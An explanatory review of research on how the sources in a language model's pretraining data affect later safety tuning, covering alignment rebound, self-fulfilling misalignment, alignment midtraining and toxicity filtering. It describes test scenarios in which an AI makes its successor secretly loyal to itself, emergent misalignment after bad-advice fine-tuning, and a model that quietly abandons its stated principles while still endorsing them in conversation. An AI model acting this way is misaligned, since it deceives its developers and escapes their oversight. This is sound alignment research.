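# How the mix of sources in pretraining data affects later safety training of language models

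## Data mixtures, safety tuning and what "harder to align" means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two broad phases. During pretraining, they train the network to continue text, using trillions of words from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. During post-training, they turn this base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that trains the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and to behave as intended.

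Developers choose how much of each source goes into pretraining mostly with capability in mind, but the choice may also affect later safety tuning. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of methods for setting these proportions, that overusing "narrow or biased sources may complicate subsequent safety alignment", and that good coverage of conversation and instruction-following can give later stages a better starting point. They cite no experiment for either claim. Both are plausible, but "complicate" and "safety" could each mean several things.

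### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Text enters a model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 0.7; at 0.01 it is 4.6. The training program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the corpus. This procedure does not distinguish kind text from cruel text, so a model that predicts the posts on a hate forum well has a low loss on them.

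Most developers do not publish what happens at each stage. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the amounts for a seven-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic documents, code, mathematics | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Smaller, chosen mix with much synthetic text | 100 billion tokens |
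| Long-context extension | Long documents plus midtraining data | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example answers to imitate | 45.4 billion tokens |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse answers | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Prompts that the model answers itself | 104,869 prompts |

Midtraining comes between the two phases. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what a model trained on, describes it as further training to improve particular skills, such as mathematics, using a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the size of each adjustment to the model shrinks towards zero.

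SFT keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example answers. DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model about fifty times smaller. In RL, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. If two of the eight are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

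Pretraining tokens outnumber SFT tokens by about 130 to 1, and only roughly 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT prompts (4%) are about safety. The RL prompts cover mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. But the later stages come last and act directly on how the model answers, so the token ratio does not establish that pretraining dominates. The prompt count also leaves out most of the text in RL, where the model wrote some 700,000 answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens each.

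### What a data mixture is

A domain is a kind of source within the corpus, such as code, books, forums or one language. A data mixture is the share of training tokens drawn from each. If domain i has share w_i, and p_i(x) is the probability of drawing text x from that domain, then the training data as a whole follow

p(x) = Σ w_i p_i(x), where every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1.

Chen and colleagues use this definition, as does *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), which also writes out what follows for the loss. Write ℓ(x) for the model's loss on text x. The expected loss is Σ_x p(x) ℓ(x). Substituting the mixture for p(x) and swapping the order of the sums gives

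L = Σ w_i L_i,

where L_i is the average loss on domain i alone. So doubling a domain's weight doubles its pull on each adjustment of the parameters. It does not follow that the finished model's behaviour is a weighted average of its sources. All domains train the same parameters, and a source with 1% of the tokens can change behaviour by much more or much less than 1%. The formula cannot say which.

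Informed people choose very different weights. *Chameleon* (2025), which proposes one method for setting them, lists five weightings of the same open corpus, in which the share of scientific preprints ranges from 0.1% to 13.4%. The default is proportional sampling, in which each domain gets its natural share of the available text. A common compromise is to raise each natural share to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to one. With T = 2, a 90/10 split between two languages becomes 75/25. Upsampling means raising a source above its natural share, by this or any other method.

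Upsampling a small source means repeating it. The number of passes over a domain is its weight times the number of tokens in the run, divided by the number of tokens in the domain. If a forum corpus of 20 billion tokens makes up 10% of a one-trillion-token run, the model trains on 100 billion forum tokens, or five passes over the corpus.

The same calculation applies to Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The first two numerical columns below come from Ettinger and colleagues, and the last is the tokens used divided by the tokens available.

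| Domain | Share of available text | Share of training mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic documents | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with mathematical notation | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Encyclopedias | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Within the web pages, the developers dropped the text that scored worst for quality and repeated the best up to seven times. They capped repetition because the benefit of extra passes shrinks quickly. They also kept purpose-made chat and question-answer data out of pretraining and saved it for later stages.

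The table has no row for forums or for hateful text. Most of what the corpus contains of either falls under "web pages", so a statement about "narrow or biased sources" often concerns text that a list of domains does not show separately. Ettinger and colleagues chose the weights by training many tiny models on different mixtures and picking the proportions that best predicted correct answers in mathematics, code and question answering. Safety was not a factor in that choice, so any effect on safety tuning was unintended.

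Filtering instead removes documents. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for harmful text that combine lists of web addresses, lists of words and trained classifiers. Filtering can leave too few tokens to fill the training budget, and researchers commonly make up the difference by repeating some of the remaining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from a 500-billion-token corpus, then resampled the remaining 453.5 billion tokens to get back to 500 billion, so the model trained on the remaining text about 1.1 times on average. A filtered model therefore differs from an unfiltered one both in missing the removed text and in training on the rest more often. The extra repetition hardly matters when a filter removes about a tenth of the corpus, but removing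 half would double the repetition of everything else.

### Four meanings of "harder to align"

Suppose two base models, A and B, differ only in their pretraining data mixtures. Saying that A is harder to align than B can mean four things, and an experiment that tests one of them usually doesn't settle the others.

"Harder to align" can be a claim about **final behaviour**, meaning that model A still behaves worse than model B after both get the same safety tuning. Tice and colleagues test this by giving four models identical SFT and DPO and then comparing them. Only the scores after tuning count here, so a base model that starts out worse isn't necessarily harder to align. One of the models in that study started worse than the ordinary baseline and finished better.

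"Harder to align" can be a claim about **tuning need**, meaning that model A reaches the same behaviour as model B but takes more examples to get there. Measuring this requires tuning copies of each base model on several amounts of safety data, say 1,000, 10,000 and 90,000 examples, and seeing how many each needs to reach a target score. A comparison at a single size can miss the difference, since with enough examples both models may score near the maximum.

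**Capability cost**, often called the safety tax, is the skill a model loses during safety tuning. The test is to run benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding before and after tuning, and check whether A loses more than B. The loss varies. When Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to a small SFT mix for a model that answers directly, its average over eight benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 27.0. In a similar trial for a model that reasons first, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Changing the data mixture can itself lower scores. Tice and colleagues report averages 2 to 4 points lower for models trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI.

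The remaining meaning is **durability**. A and B may look equally safe when tuning ends, but A may lose that safety sooner. One test is benign fine-tuning, in which researchers train the finished model further on harmless data, such as school mathematics, and then repeat the safety test. Another is attack, in which they leave the parameters unchanged and write prompts designed to get around refusals. A model can resist these prompts and still lose its refusals after a little further training, so researchers can't infer the result of one test from the other.

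### Three ways to score safety

All four meanings need some measure of safe behaviour, and the experiments in this field use three quite different ones.

To measure toxicity, researchers have a model continue a prompt, often an innocent one, and a separate classifier estimates how likely a reader is to find the continuation rude, hateful or threatening. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The two measures can disagree completely, because polite, well-organised instructions for making a poison have low toxicity but count as a successful attack. Attack success rate also doesn't account for refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refuses every request scores zero, the best possible score.

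Misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model picks or takes an action its developers would not want. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. They varied the wording and swapped the order of the options, since small models are sensitive to both. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the 45% they report for an ordinary base model on one set of questions is close to chance and is weak evidence of any settled bad intent. Picking an option in a written scenario is also quite different from carrying out the action.

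How effective safety tuning appears depends on whether the tuning data covers the behavior being measured. Tice and colleagues used standard open safety data, which mostly teaches models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, but their scenarios concern deception and the pursuit of power. Such tuning could sharply reduce attack success and leave the misalignment rate largely unchanged. Someone who saw only the misalignment rate might then blame the pretraining mixture for a problem caused by a gap in the tuning data.

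### The rival views

One view is that pretraining sets tendencies that later training only partly changes, and that can return when the effect of that training weakens. Supporters of filtering want to remove harmful sources from the corpus before training starts, arguing that a model cannot misuse what it never learned. Some researchers argue instead that including some toxic text gives the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress more easily. Others would keep the harmful material but rewrite it to add context, explanations and refusals, so that the model learns the proper response along with the material. The last view is that post-training determines how a model behaves, and that good enough tuning can make up for almost any ordinary mixture.

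## The view that pretraining sets tendencies which later training only partly changes

If safety tuning changes a model only shallowly, its pretraining data still affects its behaviour after tuning. This view depends on two claims, that tuned models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining and that the content of the corpus determines what they drift back to. A group at Peking University made the best-known argument for the first claim. Most of the evidence for the second comes from Tice and colleagues, who varied the content about AI in a pretraining corpus and then tuned the resulting models identically.

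### Why a large corpus should outweigh a small one

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A compression program can use a language model to give short codes to likely tokens. A token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 needs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 needs three. The total number of bits is the training loss in different units. Training a model on several datasets therefore amounts to finding one code that compresses all of them together.

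A model of limited size cannot fit everything. It shortens the total most by fitting the text that occurs most often, so most of its capacity goes to the largest dataset. Ji and colleagues turn this into a theorem about three datasets: a large one, D₁, for pretraining; a small one, D₂, for safety tuning; and a smaller one still, D₃, for whatever training comes afterwards. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. As D₃ grows,

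change in fit to D₂ ≈ c × k × (change in fit to D₁),

where c does not depend on the sizes of the datasets. For Olmo 3, k is about 130, so a little further training should disturb its fit to the SFT data on the order of 130 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiff one hardly stretches. In the comparison, a bigger dataset is a stiffer spring, and they call the whole effect elasticity.

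The proof relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that every token is a 0 or a 1, so all possible texts form a branching tree, and that a larger model captures the tree to a greater depth. It also assumes that text probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the theory's main weakness.

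The theorem also does not account for the order of training, which is a bigger problem for safety tuning. It describes a model trained on all the datasets merged. Suppose the pretraining data contain 10,000 texts in which someone answers a certain harmful request, and the tuning data contain 100 in which an assistant refuses it. Refusals make up about 1% of these texts, so a model that fits the merged data well will nearly always answer. Real tuned models refuse most such requests because they are trained on the refusals last.

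The direction of the change is also in doubt. Ji and colleagues prove that a "normalized" compression rate rises as D₃ grows and interpret the rise as damage. But they define this rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, which would make a rise an improvement. The proof therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than it supports the claim that further training undoes alignment, a claim that depends on the experiments.

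### What happened when researchers reversed the tuning

Ji and colleagues tested whether a model returns to an earlier stage of tuning more easily than it moves to a later one. They split a tuning dataset into three parts, trained a base model on each part in turn, and saved a copy after each. They then had each copy answer new prompts and used one copy's answers to train another. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The gaps ran from 0.0002 to about 0.1. This is consistent but fairly weak evidence. The two directions train on different text, and the earlier copies may write more predictable answers. Every copy had also already received some tuning, so the result does not show a return to the base model.

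Ji and colleagues tested what they call rebound by tuning Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then training them on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers or positive reviews scored best at first, fell fastest once training on the unsafe or negative examples began, and ended up lower than models that had seen fewer safe or positive examples. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the pull of pretraining on a model that is far from its pretrained state, and the slow phase as the model settling once it is close to that state.

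Ji and colleagues compared versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the early drop was faster in larger models. It was also faster after more pretraining, which they tested on copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of training. If this holds generally, the problem gets worse as models grow.

They also reversed the film-review test, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the rebound appeared again. The rebound is therefore not specific to harmful behaviour. If a base model already behaved well, the same effect would favour safety. That possibility is much of the appeal of changing the corpus.

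These experiments do not show that the mixture matters, because they vary how much pretraining a model had but not what was in it. A simpler explanation for the fast drop is that unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe answers whatever its pretraining, and a model with a higher starting score can lose more.

Later work suggests that the pull of pretraining is only part of the explanation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models that had been tuned one way and then trained back until their behaviour scored the same as the base model's. These models still gave the original tuning data a higher probability than a model that had never been tuned on it. On film reviews, the average log-probability per token of that data was −3.000 without the original tuning, −2.893 after 128 steps of it and −2.874 after 1,024. A pull towards pretraining cannot by itself account for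 those differences. Individual training examples also vary in how strongly they trigger the reversion, according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), so dataset size is not the only factor.

Ji and colleagues suggest that cleaning the pretraining data would make a model easier to align, but they consider it too expensive and did not try it.

### Models that act out what they read about AI

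An assistant usually starts with an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant", which cues a model trained to continue text to predict what an AI would do next. Much writing about AI, in both fiction and safety research, describes machines that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model trained on this writing may predict that an AI will behave badly when it could gain by doing so, and then behave that way itself, because it acts by producing the text it predicts. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

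*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of this idea, called the persona selection model. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training builds the assistant out of characters the model already knows, so the assistant inherits some of their traits. Some experimental support for the idea predates the work of Tice and colleagues. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which documents stating that language models cheat on their scoring made models cheat more, and documents stating the opposite made them cheat less.

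Tice and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining models from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and went through 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would be familiar with the format of the test. The four conditions differ only in what the data say about AI:

- The **unfiltered** model trained on the ordinary corpus.
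- The **filtered** model trained on a corpus without most discussion of AI.
- A third model trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs **behaving badly**.
- A fourth trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs **behaving well**.

The filter used a word list to remove any document containing certain terms, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or certain combinations of terms, such as "robot" with "kills". It caught nearly all hostile portrayals of AI, but it also removed many other documents, including a news story about a public meeting on military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course.

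Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on scenarios from the test itself. Of the test's 4,174 two-choice scenarios, 2,671 drew on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation took the good option, and about 2,800 in which it took the bad one. The documents included news reports, lectures and film plots, and each explained why the AI rejected the other option. The remaining 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook. Tice and colleagues left these without documents to test whether any effect carried over to them.

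All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model picked the bad option. The figures after tuning are for models instructed to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining data | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, after tuning | Held-out questions, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
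| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it persisted after tuning. The model trained on the ordinary corpus and then tuned had a rate of 34%, compared with 9% for the tuned model that also had the good examples. Tuning did not improve the model with good examples, and without the helpful-and-harmless instruction its rate rose from 9% to 13%. The tuning data barely covered deception and power, so tuning could add little here.

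The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models comes closest to testing ordinary data mixtures, because it involves only text that people wrote. Removing talk of AI lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the held-out ones. After tuning, the gaps were 6 and 8 points. Tuning therefore removed more than half of the ordinary corpus's effect, but some of it remained.

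Adding filtering to the good examples also made little difference, lowering the rate after tuning from 9% to 7%. Kyle O'Brien has since said that this is why he and his co-authors did not make filtering a central recommendation.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end. One version added about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. Another left midtraining unchanged and added a billion tokens after it, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining data. Both used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the original version. The figures are for the article questions, again with the helpful-and-harmless instruction after tuning.

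| When the documents were added | Good examples, base model | Good examples, after tuning | Bad examples, base model | Bad examples, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| After midtraining | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Adding good examples only briefly, at the very end of training, worked about as well as adding them throughout. Developers can therefore try the method on a base model they already have. But the result does not fit a strong version of the view, in which early training sets tendencies that later training cannot easily change. It supports the weaker claim that data of this kind have an effect post-training does not erase, even when they are added late.

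The clearest case of harmful pretraining data making a tuned model worse comes from adding bad examples late in pretraining. Both models trained this way ended at 42% or 43%, compared with 34% for the ordinary baseline.

The good examples lowered capability scores by 2 to 4 points on average, but the effect varied by test. When the examples were included throughout training, scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, while scores on a test of instruction-following did not change. The model trained with bad examples throughout also lost 3 points on average. The losses may therefore come from adding any synthetic text to a carefully balanced corpus, rather than from teaching good behaviour.

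### Results that fit the view badly

The model that had bad examples throughout finished at 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%, although it should have finished worst if models simply kept the tendencies they learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, an idea that others have also supported and tested. This probably cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the improvement came before post-training. The model's rate fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of bad documents in its data had not changed, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why.

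The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task to unrelated ones. A model trained on subtly dangerous medical advice may recommend crime or praise dictators. Tice and colleagues trained each of their four tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining condition did consistently better than the others. After training on the financial advice, the model with good examples answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

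This is a serious problem for the view that pretraining sets lasting tendencies. If good documents had given the model a deep tendency to behave well, a small amount of bad advice should not have removed it so easily. In the group's continuing work on the problem, O'Brien describes modestly positive results from documents that explain bad behaviour away, but says the method is not ready for production. Young, who works on the same research programme, reports midtraining a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a specially marked mode, aiming to confine bad behaviour to that mode.

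Tice and colleagues trained their tuned models on another 728 million tokens of benign data, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Each model stayed roughly where post-training had left it, although on the elasticity account, it should have drifted back towards the rates it had before tuning. The benefit of good examples therefore lasted, but so did the benefit of ordinary tuning. The drift that Ji and colleagues found may need training data that actively oppose the earlier tuning.

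Each condition had only one training run, at a cost of about $35,000, and the reported error margins cover differences between wordings of the questions, not differences between runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is too large to attribute easily to chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be chance, as could the small differences in capability.

The unfiltered baseline was the model most affected by the order of the options, both before and after tuning. Each question appears with its options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%. Some of the baseline's high rate may therefore come from picking by position, which would make every other model look better by comparison, including the one with bad examples.

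### Were the documents too close to the questions?

In online discussion of the paper, one reader guessed that much of the effect came from the synthetic documents being similar to the test. A model trained on thousands of accounts of an AI declining to do a particular thing may only have learned the answer to a question about that thing.

Tice and colleagues have some evidence for this. Midtraining on fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, and on stories about a virtuous character with a newly invented name both worked much worse than midtraining on documents based on the test scenarios. They accept that those documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test questions. They also suggest that most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, so a model gets far less information about how an AI should act from the same number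 of tokens.

Their main reply is that the good examples also cut the rate on the held-out questions, from 40% to 6%, even though no documents existed for those questions. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the model memorises what to do in particular scenarios.

These results do not rule out a broader effect, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on the same subjects. In nearly all the questions, one option accepts oversight despite some disadvantage, while the other gives the AI power or secrecy and includes an excuse. A model could do well on both sets by learning to recognise the first kind of option. The personality tests that Tice and colleagues ran also suggest a narrow effect. Before tuning, the model trained on good examples scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the unfiltered model, but tuning removed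 most of the difference. Broader traits such as agreeableness hardly varied at any stage.

A better answer requires tests that look less like the training documents, and the results so far are mixed. In a larger test, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), the effect held on questions like these but faded in realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acts on its own.

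### Later evidence for and against

Minder and colleagues largely avoid the closeness problem because their added text is not about test scenarios. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents in an ordinary web corpus. Half of the chosen documents were harmful and the rest were harmless. In each comment, an assistant character responds to the document in light of a written set of values. The comments average 53 tokens and make up only about 0.5% of the training text.

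They then compared models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining with models trained on the same comments only in midtraining. All the models received the same post-training. They were tested on moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that a life-saving drug trial used fabricated results and must decide whether to report it. Models with comments from the start chose the risky option less often and ranked truthfulness and justice above other values. Models with late comments did not change on either measure and, like the ordinary models, ranked learning and creativity highest.

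This is stronger support for the view than anything in Tice and colleagues' results, since here early training achieved something that late training did not. The advantage on the dilemmas also grew with scale, from about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. However, late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting prompts designed to get around refusals. The benefits also shrank when the post-training answers did not match the character in the comments, so post-training was still needed to make the assistant adopt the character learned in pretraining.

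The strongest evidence against the view comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). They invented a world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can either follow a charter of fair-dealing rules or maximise profit. The charter stands in for the written principles used in methods such as model spec midtraining. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with roughly 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit always favoured the same crew, so the model could not tell from the examples which motive was right.

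On new cases where the two motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy midtrained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. So far this is what the view predicts, since the earlier documents determined the motive that fine-tuning had left unspecified.

Then they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was the profitable crew rather than the charter's. The model had followed the charter 90% of the time, and now did so 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

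The documents also had a limited effect in cases the fine-tuning never covered. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned another version on clear demonstrations of five of the charter's seven rules, then tested the two rules that appeared only in midtraining. The model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never trained on the charter. The gain was smaller when the midtraining documents only described the rules and didn't show them in action.

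These experiments support a limited version of the view. What a model reads before post-training can decide how it behaves where post-training leaves the matter open, as the Olmo safety data did with deception and power. But even a few later examples can override that influence if they make the intended behaviour clear. A supporter of the view can fairly reply that Baines and colleagues added their documents to finished base models, and that the same documents spread through pretraining might have had a more lasting effect. The gap that Minder and colleagues found between early and late comments offers some support for that reply.

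## The view that harmful sources should be removed before training

If later training only partly changes what a model learned in pretraining, developers could try keeping harmful text out of the corpus. A model that has never read how to make a particular weapon cannot recite the method, however a user words the request. Safety tuning trains a model to withhold information it still has, and users can get around that with a well-designed prompt or a little more training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once learned.

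The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can screen prompts and answers and take the model offline. But users of an open-weight model can switch off any screening and retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies they have downloaded.

### How filters choose what to remove

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words that rule out any document containing them. Blocklists take little enough compute to run over billions of pages, but they ignore context, so a list that includes "sex" removes medical advice as well as pornography.

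A classifier is a trained model that scores each document, typically from 0 (probably harmless) to 1 (probably harmful). Developers pick a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, scored a large web corpus for toxicity with a classifier trained on online comments that people had rated. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of the corpus, 0.7 removed 14%, and 0.3 removed 39%.

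Even a good classifier removes a lot of harmless text when harmful text is rare. Suppose 1% of a corpus is harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful documents and 2% of the rest. Out of every 10,000 documents, it removes 90 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, and misses 10 harmful ones. More than two-thirds of what it removes is harmless. Raising the threshold for removal would keep more of the harmless documents but also miss more of the harmful ones.

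Text that filtering misses can matter, because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations inside English documents. A developer who removes whole documents to catch such fragments has to discard a lot of good text too.

Rathi and Radford propose filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, the model still reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other version, token removal, also replaces them with a placeholder. They tested both on medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute.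 After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods had a bigger effect on larger models.

Developers also filter for reasons unrelated to safety. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. It then compared quality filters by their efficiency,

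e = (q_kept − q_all) / r,

where q_all is the average quality of the text before filtering, q_kept is the average quality of what remains, and r is the share of tokens removed. A language model rates quality from 0 to 4. A filter that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the average from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 3, while removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Standard quality rules would have discarded 80% to 88% of the web text on science, code and mathematics that Reflection kept, about 1.8 trillion tokens.

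Reflection also filtered harmful content and personal data out of Beam's pretraining data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures reflect all of Beam's training, so they do not isolate the effect of the filter.

### What toxicity filters do to a model

Longpre and colleagues ran the first large public experiment on choices about pretraining data. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing the age of the data, the filters or the sources. They fine-tuned models on labelled examples before testing how well they recognised toxic text, and measured toxic output with prompts designed to draw out insults and stereotypes.

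Toxicity filtering reduced models' ability both to generate toxic text and to recognise it. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text ranked lowest on both. The model that recognised toxic text best was trained with an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

Filtering also made models slightly worse at answering ordinary questions. The strictest toxicity filter lowered scores by an average of 2.7%, but it removed 39% of the corpus, which could account for the drop. Removing only the most toxic 5% of the corpus lowered scores by 0.7%, while removing the least toxic 8% raised them by 1.7%. The content of the removed text therefore seems to matter as well as the amount, although each result comes from a single training run.

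Longpre and colleagues found that a quality filter, which keeps text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, improved most question-answering scores but made the models produce more toxic text. This may be partly because books score high on quality and also contain more profanity and sexual content than any other source in the study. Books cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output.

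They also removed whole sources, one at a time, from a corpus called the Pile. The table shows the average percentage change for six of the nine sources, compared with a model trained on the full corpus.

| Source removed | Share of corpus | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% | −4.8% |
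| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% | −0.1% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% | −1.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% | +4.2% | −0.3% |
| Social sources | 1.2% | +0.1% | +0.4% | +0.4% |

Removing social sources, which a developer might suspect first, changed almost nothing, perhaps because they made up so little of the corpus. Removing books reduced toxic output most but clearly weakened other skills. The reduction is also uncertain, because most of it comes from one of the three tests, where the rate fell from 4.6 to 4.0 with error margins of 0.7 and 0.8.

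None of these models went through safety tuning, so the study cannot show directly whether filtering makes a model harder to align. But it shows that fine-tuning on labelled examples did not fully make up for what filtering had removed. Longpre and colleagues recommend keeping the model's ability to recognise toxic text and using later methods to reduce toxic output.

### Whose text the filters remove

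The clearest evidence of what blocklists discard comes from C4, a widely used web corpus. Its creators removed every document containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that the blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, and about a fifth of the tokens.

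Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

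The blocklist also affected dialects unequally. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model built from tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In the final corpus, only 0.07% of documents were in African American English. Without the blocklist, the share would still have been only about 0.1%, so the blocklist was not the main cause of the scarcity.

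Classifiers can have the same problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied methods that reduce toxicity after pretraining, including further training on non-toxic text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method doubled GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. Another method, at a strong setting, raised perplexity on African American English from about three times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times.

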